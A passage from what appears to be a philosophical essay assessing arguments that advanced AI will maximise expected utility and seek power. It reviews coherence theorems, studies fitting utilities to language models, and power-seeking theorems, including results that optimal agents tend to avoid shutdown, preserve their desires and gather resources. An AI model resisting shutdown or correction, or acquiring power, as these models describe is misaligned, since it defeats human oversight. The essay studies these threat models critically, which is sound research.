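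Bales concludes that AI systems will probably move towards expected utility maximisation without necessarily getting very close to it. The pressure to move in that direction should be strongest in situations a system often meets and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that deals with people all day might be nearly immune to every trick people can play, which would fit Yudkowsky's remark about how such a machine would look to humans. How fast losses from exploitation would drive an agent out of a competitive market is a separate question.

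### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false as it stands, because an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. The agents that Thornley and Petersen describe avoid them despite having incomplete preferences, which no single utility function represents. Gustafsson may be right that such agents are irrational, but he would need a further argument to show that they are less capable.

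A weaker premise is much more plausible, namely that capable agents will tend to lack strict preference cycles that would leave them worse off in the situations they usually face, and will look roughly like expected-utility maximisers to anyone less capable. This premise rests mainly on judgements about losses, incentives and training, and less on the theorems, so it could be wrong about particular kinds of AI, depending on how people build them.

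The weaker premise may still be enough for the motive route. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that without completeness, a set of expected utilities can represent an agent's preferences even when a single one cannot. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher. An agent that can't decide between promoting art and promoting science may still prefer more money to less, because money would help with both. If premise 3 is right that most goals favour power, being unable to rank some of its goals would not by itself remove an agent's reason to seek power. It would do so only if some of those goals counted against having power, which might happen if the agent's designers had deliberately left it with no preference about being switched off.

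## Whether consistent choices amount to goals about the world

According to premise 2, capable agents have goals about the world. Defenders of the motive route have often treated this as a consequence of premise 1, since an agent that maximises expected utility must be maximising something. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the agent could be maximising almost anything, including its own fidgeting. His objection applies even to an agent that satisfies all four axioms, so it does not depend on the failure of the arguments for completeness.

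### Utilities over whole histories

The outcomes in the previous section were things like oranges, contracts and pizzas, but expected utility theory puts no limit on what can count as an outcome. An outcome could be the whole history of the universe, including every movement the agent makes. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far, and let a policy π be a complete rule of behaviour, so that π(h) is what the agent does next after history h. For any policy whatever, we can define a utility for each action a:

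u(a, h) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can beat that, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever π is. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is an expected-utility maximiser if π lists its twitches, and so is a rock if π prescribes doing nothing. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions two other ways to make sense of the twitching. The robot might care about outcomes and want exactly the universe that is unfolding, including its twitches. Or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, so that twitching is as good as anything else.

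The same freedom means that no one can prove an agent inconsistent from its behaviour without assuming something about what it values. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, like the academic with her three contracts. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted a few days in Paris. An agent that keeps swapping contracts might likewise enjoy the swaps.

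Shah concludes that knowing a machine maximises expected utility doesn't tell us how it will behave, let alone that it will be dangerous. We can reach the same conclusion by imagining a world without chance, in which a machine foresees exactly what each action will lead to. The axioms about lotteries would be irrelevant there, leaving only completeness and transitivity, which together mean just that the machine can rank outcomes. If superintelligent machines are dangerous, they would presumably be dangerous in that world too, but knowing that a machine can rank outcomes doesn't tell us which ones it ranks highest.

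### Utilities over later states

Suppose a warehouse robot's utility depends only on how many crates are on the shelves at six o'clock. Any two policies that lead to the same number of crates are then equally good. If utility rises with the number of crates and the robot could shelve at least one, twitching all day isn't the best policy, because it shelves none. The theory therefore rules out some behaviour when utilities depend only on later states of the world and the agent isn't indifferent between them.

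Premise 3 requires utilities like the warehouse robot's. A full battery, a second robot and the absence of anyone likely to switch it off could all increase the number of crates. The twitching robot, by contrast, is a perfect maximiser with no use for power, because it already scores 1 at every step whatever its surroundings. Electricity wouldn't raise its score, and fetching some would lower it if π doesn't include doing so.

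Most familiar preferences lie between these two. Someone who won't lie even when it would help them has a preference about their present action, but they also have plans for the future. The later state can also cover more than one moment, since the robot might care about the number of crates at every hour of the day. But the description of the state must leave out some of the history. If it included a perfect record of the robot's movements, any behaviour would again fit some utility function.

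*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is that a utility function can describe coherent choices briefly. Listing an agent's choice between every two of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 entries, while a utility function needs only 500 numbers. The twitching robot's utility function saves no space, because it just lists the twitches one by one. The warehouse robot's utility function fits in a sentence and also predicts what the robot will do when someone blocks its usual aisle. If having a goal means that a short utility function predicts an agent's behaviour in new situations, then premise 2 is a claim about particular machines, and mathematics alone cannot settle it.

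### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Her first reason is that coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others, even though Shah's argument shows that it makes none impossible.

Her second point is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its choices. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to include morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by limiting it to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership without morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it internally has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money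 by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

She also expects such changes to make behavior look more like the pursuit of a goal. Suppose a creature is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. It will then waste less, and so pursue more effectively whatever it was already pursuing. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities gets less done than it would under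 any one of them. Grace thinks that very few processes of this kind would end with a robot that only wants to twitch.

She doesn't claim that advanced AI will tend to have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It evidently hasn't been strong enough to make people consistent about Allais's gambles in hundreds of thousands of years, though engineers may work faster than evolution. She concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply at all to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, and that people could deliberately build a coherent system without goals. For some odd preferences, there is also no internal pressure to change. An agent that always values red balls more on Tuesdays is consistent, although its owner may want to change it.

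Grace's summary for AI Impacts lists the conditions under which an agent will reform itself. The agent must notice the inconsistency, expect losses big enough to bother about, and be able to alter its own preferences. It must also take the loss as a reason to change, when it could instead infer that losing money is good, since it liked every trade that led to the loss. A language model in ordinary use can't rewrite itself, so it probably fails at least one of these conditions, and most of the pressure to become consistent has to come through its developers.

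Grace's reply makes plausible a weaker version of premise 2, that a system that already cares somewhat about results will tend to pursue them more effectively as it becomes more consistent. The reply doesn't explain why a system would care about results in the first place. The obvious explanation is that developers reward systems for achieving results during training, and this explanation doesn't rely on coherence theorems.

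### Convergent rationality

David Krueger's essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* discusses another possible explanation, the thesis that intelligent systems grow more rational. If it were true, even a machine built to follow fixed rules, such as never deceiving anyone, would gradually come to choose its actions by their results. Limiting a machine's rationality would then be an unreliable way to keep it safe.

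Krueger suspects that imperfectly rational agents try to improve themselves but have limits they won't cross. He compares this to counting. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one will never reach the first infinite number, and an agent might likewise never reach a kind of rationality it lacked at the start.

A commenter on the essay illustrates the case for convergence with an agent that is perfectly rational except that it is certain that 51 is prime. If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it expects any competent machine to discover that 51 is prime. The successor instead finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so the flaw disappears without anyone trying to remove it. This argument about mistaken beliefs doesn't carry over easily to preferences. A successor can't check a preference against the facts, and as Bales noted, an agent with circular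 preferences will regard any repair as a change for the worse in at least one respect.

Krueger thinks the main argument against the thesis is that rationality looks like a design choice, since engineers can make a system short-sighted or give it a faulty model of its surroundings. Some recent evidence supports him. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained a small language model to choose investments with a set degree of risk aversion. In one trial they aimed for a coefficient of 0.0045, and the model's choices between investments it had not seen in training implied one of 0.00456. The training produced almost exactly the intended preference, but the trial covered only one narrow kind of choice and did not put the model under later pressure to drop that preference.

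A system can also get around its limits. Krueger recalls a learning agent without a memory that began to store information in its environment. A commenter remembers it as a simulated robot that used the position of its arms. Krueger also thinks it is broadly correct that the simplest way for a network to solve a hard enough task may be to develop an internal process that pursues goals.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model isn't an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that systems which optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all the systems a network could become. That small share is weak evidence that training won't produce an optimiser, because training doesn't select systems at random. Programs that play chess well are also a vanishingly small share of all programs, yet developers routinely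 produce them.

### Useful systems that are not agents

Drexler proposes that people could have very advanced AI without building agents, which would make premise 2 irrelevant if everyone adopted his proposal. A navigation app is a simple example of a system that isn't an agent. It searches thousands of routes and picks the fastest, but it doesn't try to keep its servers running or to stop the driver from closing it.

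Critics reply that the app can ignore such things because it considers only the map people have given it. A system that could plan a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have to learn how laboratories, budgets and regulators work, and would therefore know that money and influence help. The system might still only write the plan and leave people to carry it out. But if people follow the plan without understanding it, the machine is in effect acting through them, and if they do understand it, they could save time by letting the machine carry it out.

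Competition strengthens this reply. A commenter on Krueger's essay gives three reasons to expect agents even if other designs are possible. People have goals in the real world, and an agent is generally the most effective way to achieve them, at least until it becomes too powerful to control. Developers may also try to build something that isn't an agent and fail. Even if every careful developer refrained from building agents, it would be hard to get everyone else to refrain forever. There is already some market evidence for the first reason. Buchanan and Foster describe language models that negotiate for their users and settle economic trade-offs without a person's direct input.

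These are good reasons to think that agents will exist. They don't show that systems without goals will be rare or useless, and such systems could greatly affect whether people can keep the agents in check. But the argument for long-run dominance requires only that some very capable systems be agents, so the existence of harmless alternatives doesn't refute it.

### Fitting utilities to language models

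Researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI systems are, but they define coherence differently. Some measure how well a utility function fits a model's choices, some test whether its preferences stay consistent when the options or the setting change, and others measure how random its errors are. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the fit to a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

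P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the two averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. This fit is more than the trivial one Shah had in mind, because the outcomes are mostly states of the world and a short list of numbers predicts a much larger set of choices.

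Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. Larger models also valued intermediate situations more consistently according to where those situations would probably lead, a pattern that disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

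That last result comes closest to testing whether the fitted utilities guide behaviour, but it is a fairly weak test because the model only has to name a painting. It doesn't have to do anything to save one or give up anything it prefers.

One of their results also points away from coherence. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay. The larger the model, the better a hyperbolic curve fit its answers, and such curves also describe people's choices. Agents that discount hyperbolically tend to change their minds as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, since $1,500 / 2.2 is about $682. But it prefers $1,500 in three years to $1,000 in two years, because their present values are about $326 and $294. If it applies the same rule two years later, it will want to switch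 to the $1,000, and might pay to do so. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, and they stress that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. If the reversals do occur, larger models are more consistent in how they compare outcomes, but their preferences still change as time passes.

### Whether the preferences carry over

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think genuine preferences should extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers a small pay rise to an extra public holiday, it should also prefer a large pay rise to the holiday.

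They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, from the least to the most desirable version. Another model helped to screen out ladders whose order was unclear. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from elsewhere, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model chose the step. If p₁ is this win rate for the lowest step and p₇ for the highest, a coherent model should satisfy

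p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Each model produced 3,000 such curves, one for each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement. The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that never fall.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
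| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and it helped Nano, the smallest, most. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-sized model without it. Reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, however. Greater size didn't reliably help, since Mini scored higher than the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale, and suggest that training small models on the output of large ones may make the small ones more coherent. Three sizes of one model are thin evidence for either claim.

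When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, most of them picked the better one at least 95% of the time. So a model could pick the better of two outcomes and still choose it over a third outcome less often than it chose the worse one.

The scores need careful interpretation, though, because a single reversed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. On average, the closest curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. The test is also lenient in one way, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but only about 60% of its curves showed a reliable upward trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest score of the six models in the table, while 86% of its curves showed such a trend. Opus may have had preferences too strong for seven steps to change, or it may have paid little attention to the steps, and the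 score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between the same options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change by a factor of 2.47 would make that about 25 or about four American lives.

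Small changes of wording had much less effect. Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks relied largely on such changes, which suggests that they missed an important source of variation. In a separate test that ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, so greater capability didn't bring greater stability.

A defender of fitted utilities could reply that choosing an example for a school essay is a different choice from choosing one for a video. The tourist in Paris made the same kind of defence. This reply may be right in some cases, but if every change of task counts as a change of outcome, the utility function becomes as long as the list of behaviour it is supposed to explain, like the twitching robot's. For premise 3, whether the broad rankings are stable probably matters more than the exact rates of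 exchange, because an agent can have reason to acquire resources without assigning a fixed value to everything it might do with them.

### One ordering or several

Mazeika and colleagues treated cycles and other inconsistencies as random noise around a single set of utilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. If each option has a fixed score and all the scores are equally noisy, then a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

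When asked whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred to kill the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several consistent orderings and that each answer draws on one of them, much as three company directors with consistent views can produce a cycle when they vote. A statistical model with several orderings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ordering. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its choices about which jokes were funnier required about three.

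Their test doesn't refute everything in the earlier study, since Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others, and unequal noise can break the rule without any cycles. A real cycle, such as the one with the athlete, is harder to reconcile with that study, because no set of average utilities can produce it. But several orderings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two American cities had more people, and it took almost five orderings to account for one model's answers, presumably because the model was guessing in different ways.

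Buchanan and Foster found much more consistency in a simpler setting. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. After the researchers corrected for the order of the options, no model favoured an investment that was worse in both respects. Eleven of the 12 scored above 0.95 out of 1 for transitivity, and the other scored 0.857. Adding a third investment that was clearly inferior to one of the first two should not have changed the relative odds of choosing between the original pair, but on a scale where 1 means no effect, the scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The third investment mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and it could change the choice itself only when the two were nearly equal.

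Clear numbers probably explain much of the contrast with the jokes and dilemmas, although nobody has tested this directly. The explanation fits Bales's expectation that systems will be most coherent when they often face a kind of choice and their mistakes are easy to exploit.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele and colleagues set preferences aside and looked at mistakes. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error on a task into two parts:

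error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains when the model's answers to the same question are averaged, and variance is the scatter around that average. If the right answer is A, a model that always answers B has only bias, while one that alternates among B, C and D has a lot of variance. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If its total error falls from 10 to 2 while its variance falls from 4 to 1.6, its incoherence rises from 40% to 80%.

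Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, but a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

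Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bigger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

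This seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues, who found that reasoning made most models more coherent. The two studies measured different things and varied reasoning differently. Ajayi and colleagues switched it on or off, while the strongest effect in Hägele and colleagues' study came from attempts that happened to run long. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all but one. Averaging several attempts reduced it further, since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

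Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure gives this only limited support, because random mistakes make an agent less effective without showing that it lacks a goal. If a darts player's throws scatter evenly around the bullseye, the error is all variance and no bias, but the player is still aiming at the bullseye. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that if training does reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

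The programming tasks are still better evidence for premise 2 than any questionnaire. A system that edits a program, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail is steering towards a later state of the world, and a short description of that state predicts much of what the system does. A modest form of premise 2 is therefore probably true of existing systems. But their goals may last only as long as the task, and an agent that wants one program to pass its tests by this evening has far less use for power than one whose goals have no end date.

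## Power as a means to most goals: the formal results

Premise 3 rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's version, certain means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He supported it with examples, but exceptions are easy to find. An agent that wants only to stop existing, for instance, has no use for survival. To find out how rare the exceptions are, theorists have to decide how to count goals, which situations to consider and how to define power. Several have now proved theorems, and their results differ mainly because they made these choices differently. Their models mostly leave out the downsides of acquiring power, so they bear more directly on whether power is useful than on whether agents would pursue it.

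### Keeping options open

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it visits that state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

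Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in this model as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the largest discounted total that an agent with reward function R can expect to collect from state s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

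In their main example, a robot must make one irreversible move. It can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut itself down for good. Each room has two spots. The robot can stay indefinitely at either spot in the right room, but in the left room it can stay only at spot A and must leave spot B after one step each time it visits.

Suppose we draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down can only remain in one state, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At a spot in the right room, the robot can stay at the better of two spots, so its power is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. At spot A in the left room, it can be at the better of the two spots only on every other step, so its power is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

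These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew that the robot cared only about being off, shutdown would give it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on one particular way of drawing rewards. They take any reward function and consider all its relabellings, which are the reward functions we get by rearranging the same rewards among the states. An option tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

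Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end the game with a cherry or an apple. If the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
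| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six favour staying alive, simply because two of the three endings require it.

The proof for the two rooms uses the same idea. If a reward function makes the left room better, exchanging the two rooms' rewards, spot for spot, gives a reward function that makes the right room better. The reverse isn't always true, because the robot can stay at either spot in the right room, and some reward functions make that room better both before and after the exchange. This result holds for every value of γ.

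The result about shutdown is more general, but it assumes that the robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. Besides shutting down, the robot can stay at spot A or at either spot in the right room. At least three times as many relabellings therefore favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, shutdown is best about 24% of the time.

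Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Their theorems cover only agents that choose optimally and can observe everything relevant about their surroundings.

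Even in such models, agents don't always choose the position with the most power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an essay that corrected the interpretation of an earlier theorem, gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school keeps all three careers open, because the student can still go to college afterwards. But for most ways of valuing the careers, the student should go straight to college, because trade school would be a detour. In a small model of a detour, Turner and colleagues found that a position with a power of 3/4 was a better choice than one with a power of 2/3 only a third of the time. The theorems give firmer predictions about irreversible forks, where taking one path means giving up everything on the other.

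Power also depends on what an agent knows how to do. We wouldn't say that lottery players have the power to win just because they could pick the right numbers. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two branches. One leads to two endings that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one specific action among an astronomical number of others. A beginner has more power in the first branch, while an agent that can find those actions has more in the second. A superintelligent agent might therefore value positions that look useless to people.

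Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally. They call a decision-making method retargetable if, whenever one setting of its parameters leads to death, some swap within that setting leads to survival instead. If n such swaps exist and always give different results, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has five possible first moves. If an agent greedily picks the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many relabellings make it choose some other move as make it go down.

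This version of the argument doesn't need premise 1, since it applies to many agents that don't maximise expected utility. It also uses "seek" in a very weak sense. An agent that picks its ending at random survives Pac-Man two times out of three, so it counts as tending to seek power, although it doesn't want anything. The theorem is about numbers of outcomes. If far more outcomes require power than don't, most ways of aiming a system will aim it at one that does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

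### Dreamland and relabelled goals

Counting states gives strange results if we can add states at will. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of each room, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If Dreamland has 100 states and each state's reward is drawn independently, a robot that cares about its long-run average reward would choose Dreamland about 97% of the time.

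Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept the prediction, but then the danger is easy to fix, because people could offer Dreamland to machines that won't accept shutdown. Or they can reject it, presumably because a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states isn't what matters, so we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

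The best reply is probably to reject the prediction and give a reason for treating the rooms differently from Dreamland. A machine that cares about the outside world has no reason to distinguish between states in Dreamland, because the world goes on in the same way in all of them. If the spots in the two rooms stand for different things the machine could do to the world, they remain separate outcomes. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, as shutdown did, and most relabellings favour the rooms. This preserves the conclusion, but only by using premise 2 to decide which states to count, so the theorem no longer gives a prediction that holds whatever the agent cares about.

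Thorstad's deeper objection to relabelling is that exchanging values on paper doesn't change what the robot does. Suppose the robot values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left room at 2 and each spot in the right room at 1. It will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one spot in the right room, a robot with the new values will go right. But the new values matter for this robot only if it could easily have ended up with them.

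Thorstad compares this to a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Half of the relabellings favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, and valued those outcomes at −150 and −500, three-quarters of the relabellings would favour a crime. But the man is hardly more likely to commit a crime just because he has more crimes to choose from. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with a reasonable upbringing would be similar, since it would need much less than perfect training to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down.

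In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make. Turner and colleagues concede that some relabellings are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

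Turner and Tadepalli's account predates Thorstad's objections but suggests an answer to the one about relabelling. They attribute retargetability to the training process, so the relabelled goals represent what developers could have produced by setting up the training differently. Whether those goals matter depends on how reliably developers can specify the goals they want, which the theorems don't show. Almost every ten-digit phone number is the wrong one, but callers usually get through because they dial carefully. The number of bad goals would be irrelevant if developers could specify goals that reliably, but it is a good reason to worry if they specify them poorly.

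### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its desires, he reasons, we should treat the desires of a superintelligence that nobody designed carefully as a random draw. He calls his imaginary agent Sia. Her desires assign a number to every world, meaning every complete way that history could go, and he makes three assumptions about the draw:

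- The expected number is the same for every world.
- For each world, the number is as likely to fall a given distance above its expected value as below it.
- Knowing how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow also lets Sia care about her own acts. A world in which she steals paperclips is different from one in which she buys the same number, and she may strongly prefer either one to the other. So two different acts can never lead to the same world.

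If Sia has only two options, these assumptions give no reason to expect one choice over the other. For any set of desires that favours one option, there is an equally likely set that favours the other, obtained by reflecting every number around the expected value. With more options, or with several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of independent draws tend to vary less than single draws. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while another spreads its chances evenly over four. If the utilities of all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the second act's expected utility varies only half as much from one possible Sia to another, so it is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three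 acts that leave progressively more to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She could end up with a and her current desires, b and her current desires, or a and new desires. She can get either of the first two outcomes by keeping her desires, so if each of the three is equally likely to be the one she now prefers most, the probability that she keeps them is two thirds.

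The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting, so if each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. This is true even though, between any two prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

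These biases may all be slight. Gallow points out that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose either. He also proves that in a one-off choice among three acts, Sia has at least a 25% chance of taking any given act, however strange it looks.

None of the biases favours survival, self-improvement or resources as such. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would decide. If she is a new and disruptive presence in the world, her survival might also make the future less predictable than her death would. The bias towards situations that may offer more choices can also work against survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six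 chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, she will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

This model gives little reason to expect agents to seek resources, because resources often help an agent to do more without giving it more options. Suppose Sia can pull one of ten small levers or, if she first acquires a lot of energy, one of ten large ones. Each lever leads to a different world. If all twenty worlds are equally likely to be her favourite, she has no more than an even chance of wanting the energy, although most people would expect her to want it so that she can have a bigger effect on the world.

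This depends on the assumption that her desires for different worlds are independent, which is probably the model's biggest weakness as a guide to real machines. The warehouse robot of the previous section likes 91 crates on the shelves slightly more than 90, and 90 slightly more than 89. Gallow's assumptions make such orderly desires extremely rare. Thorstad describes a different model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the utility it gets from each. The agent doesn't mind draining regions it doesn't care about, and it strictly prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for it elsewhere. Resources matter in this model because the agent can use them in any region to get more of what it wants there.

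Gallow's random desires are also utilities over whole histories, like those of the twitching robot in Shah's objection, so they unsurprisingly predict little. His result is still a problem for anyone who bases the case for instrumental convergence on ignorance alone. If we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants, we can't assume that its desires are orderly, that they concern only outcomes, or that it would be willing to interrupt its favourite activity to gather resources.

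### Comparing positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a version of the thesis that relies less than Turner's on the details of agents' goals and surroundings. His agents move through decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of finitely many outcomes. They maximise expected utility, and utility depends only on the final outcome. Tarsney defends expected utility maximisation as an assumption about what it means to choose good means to an end, but he doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must do it.

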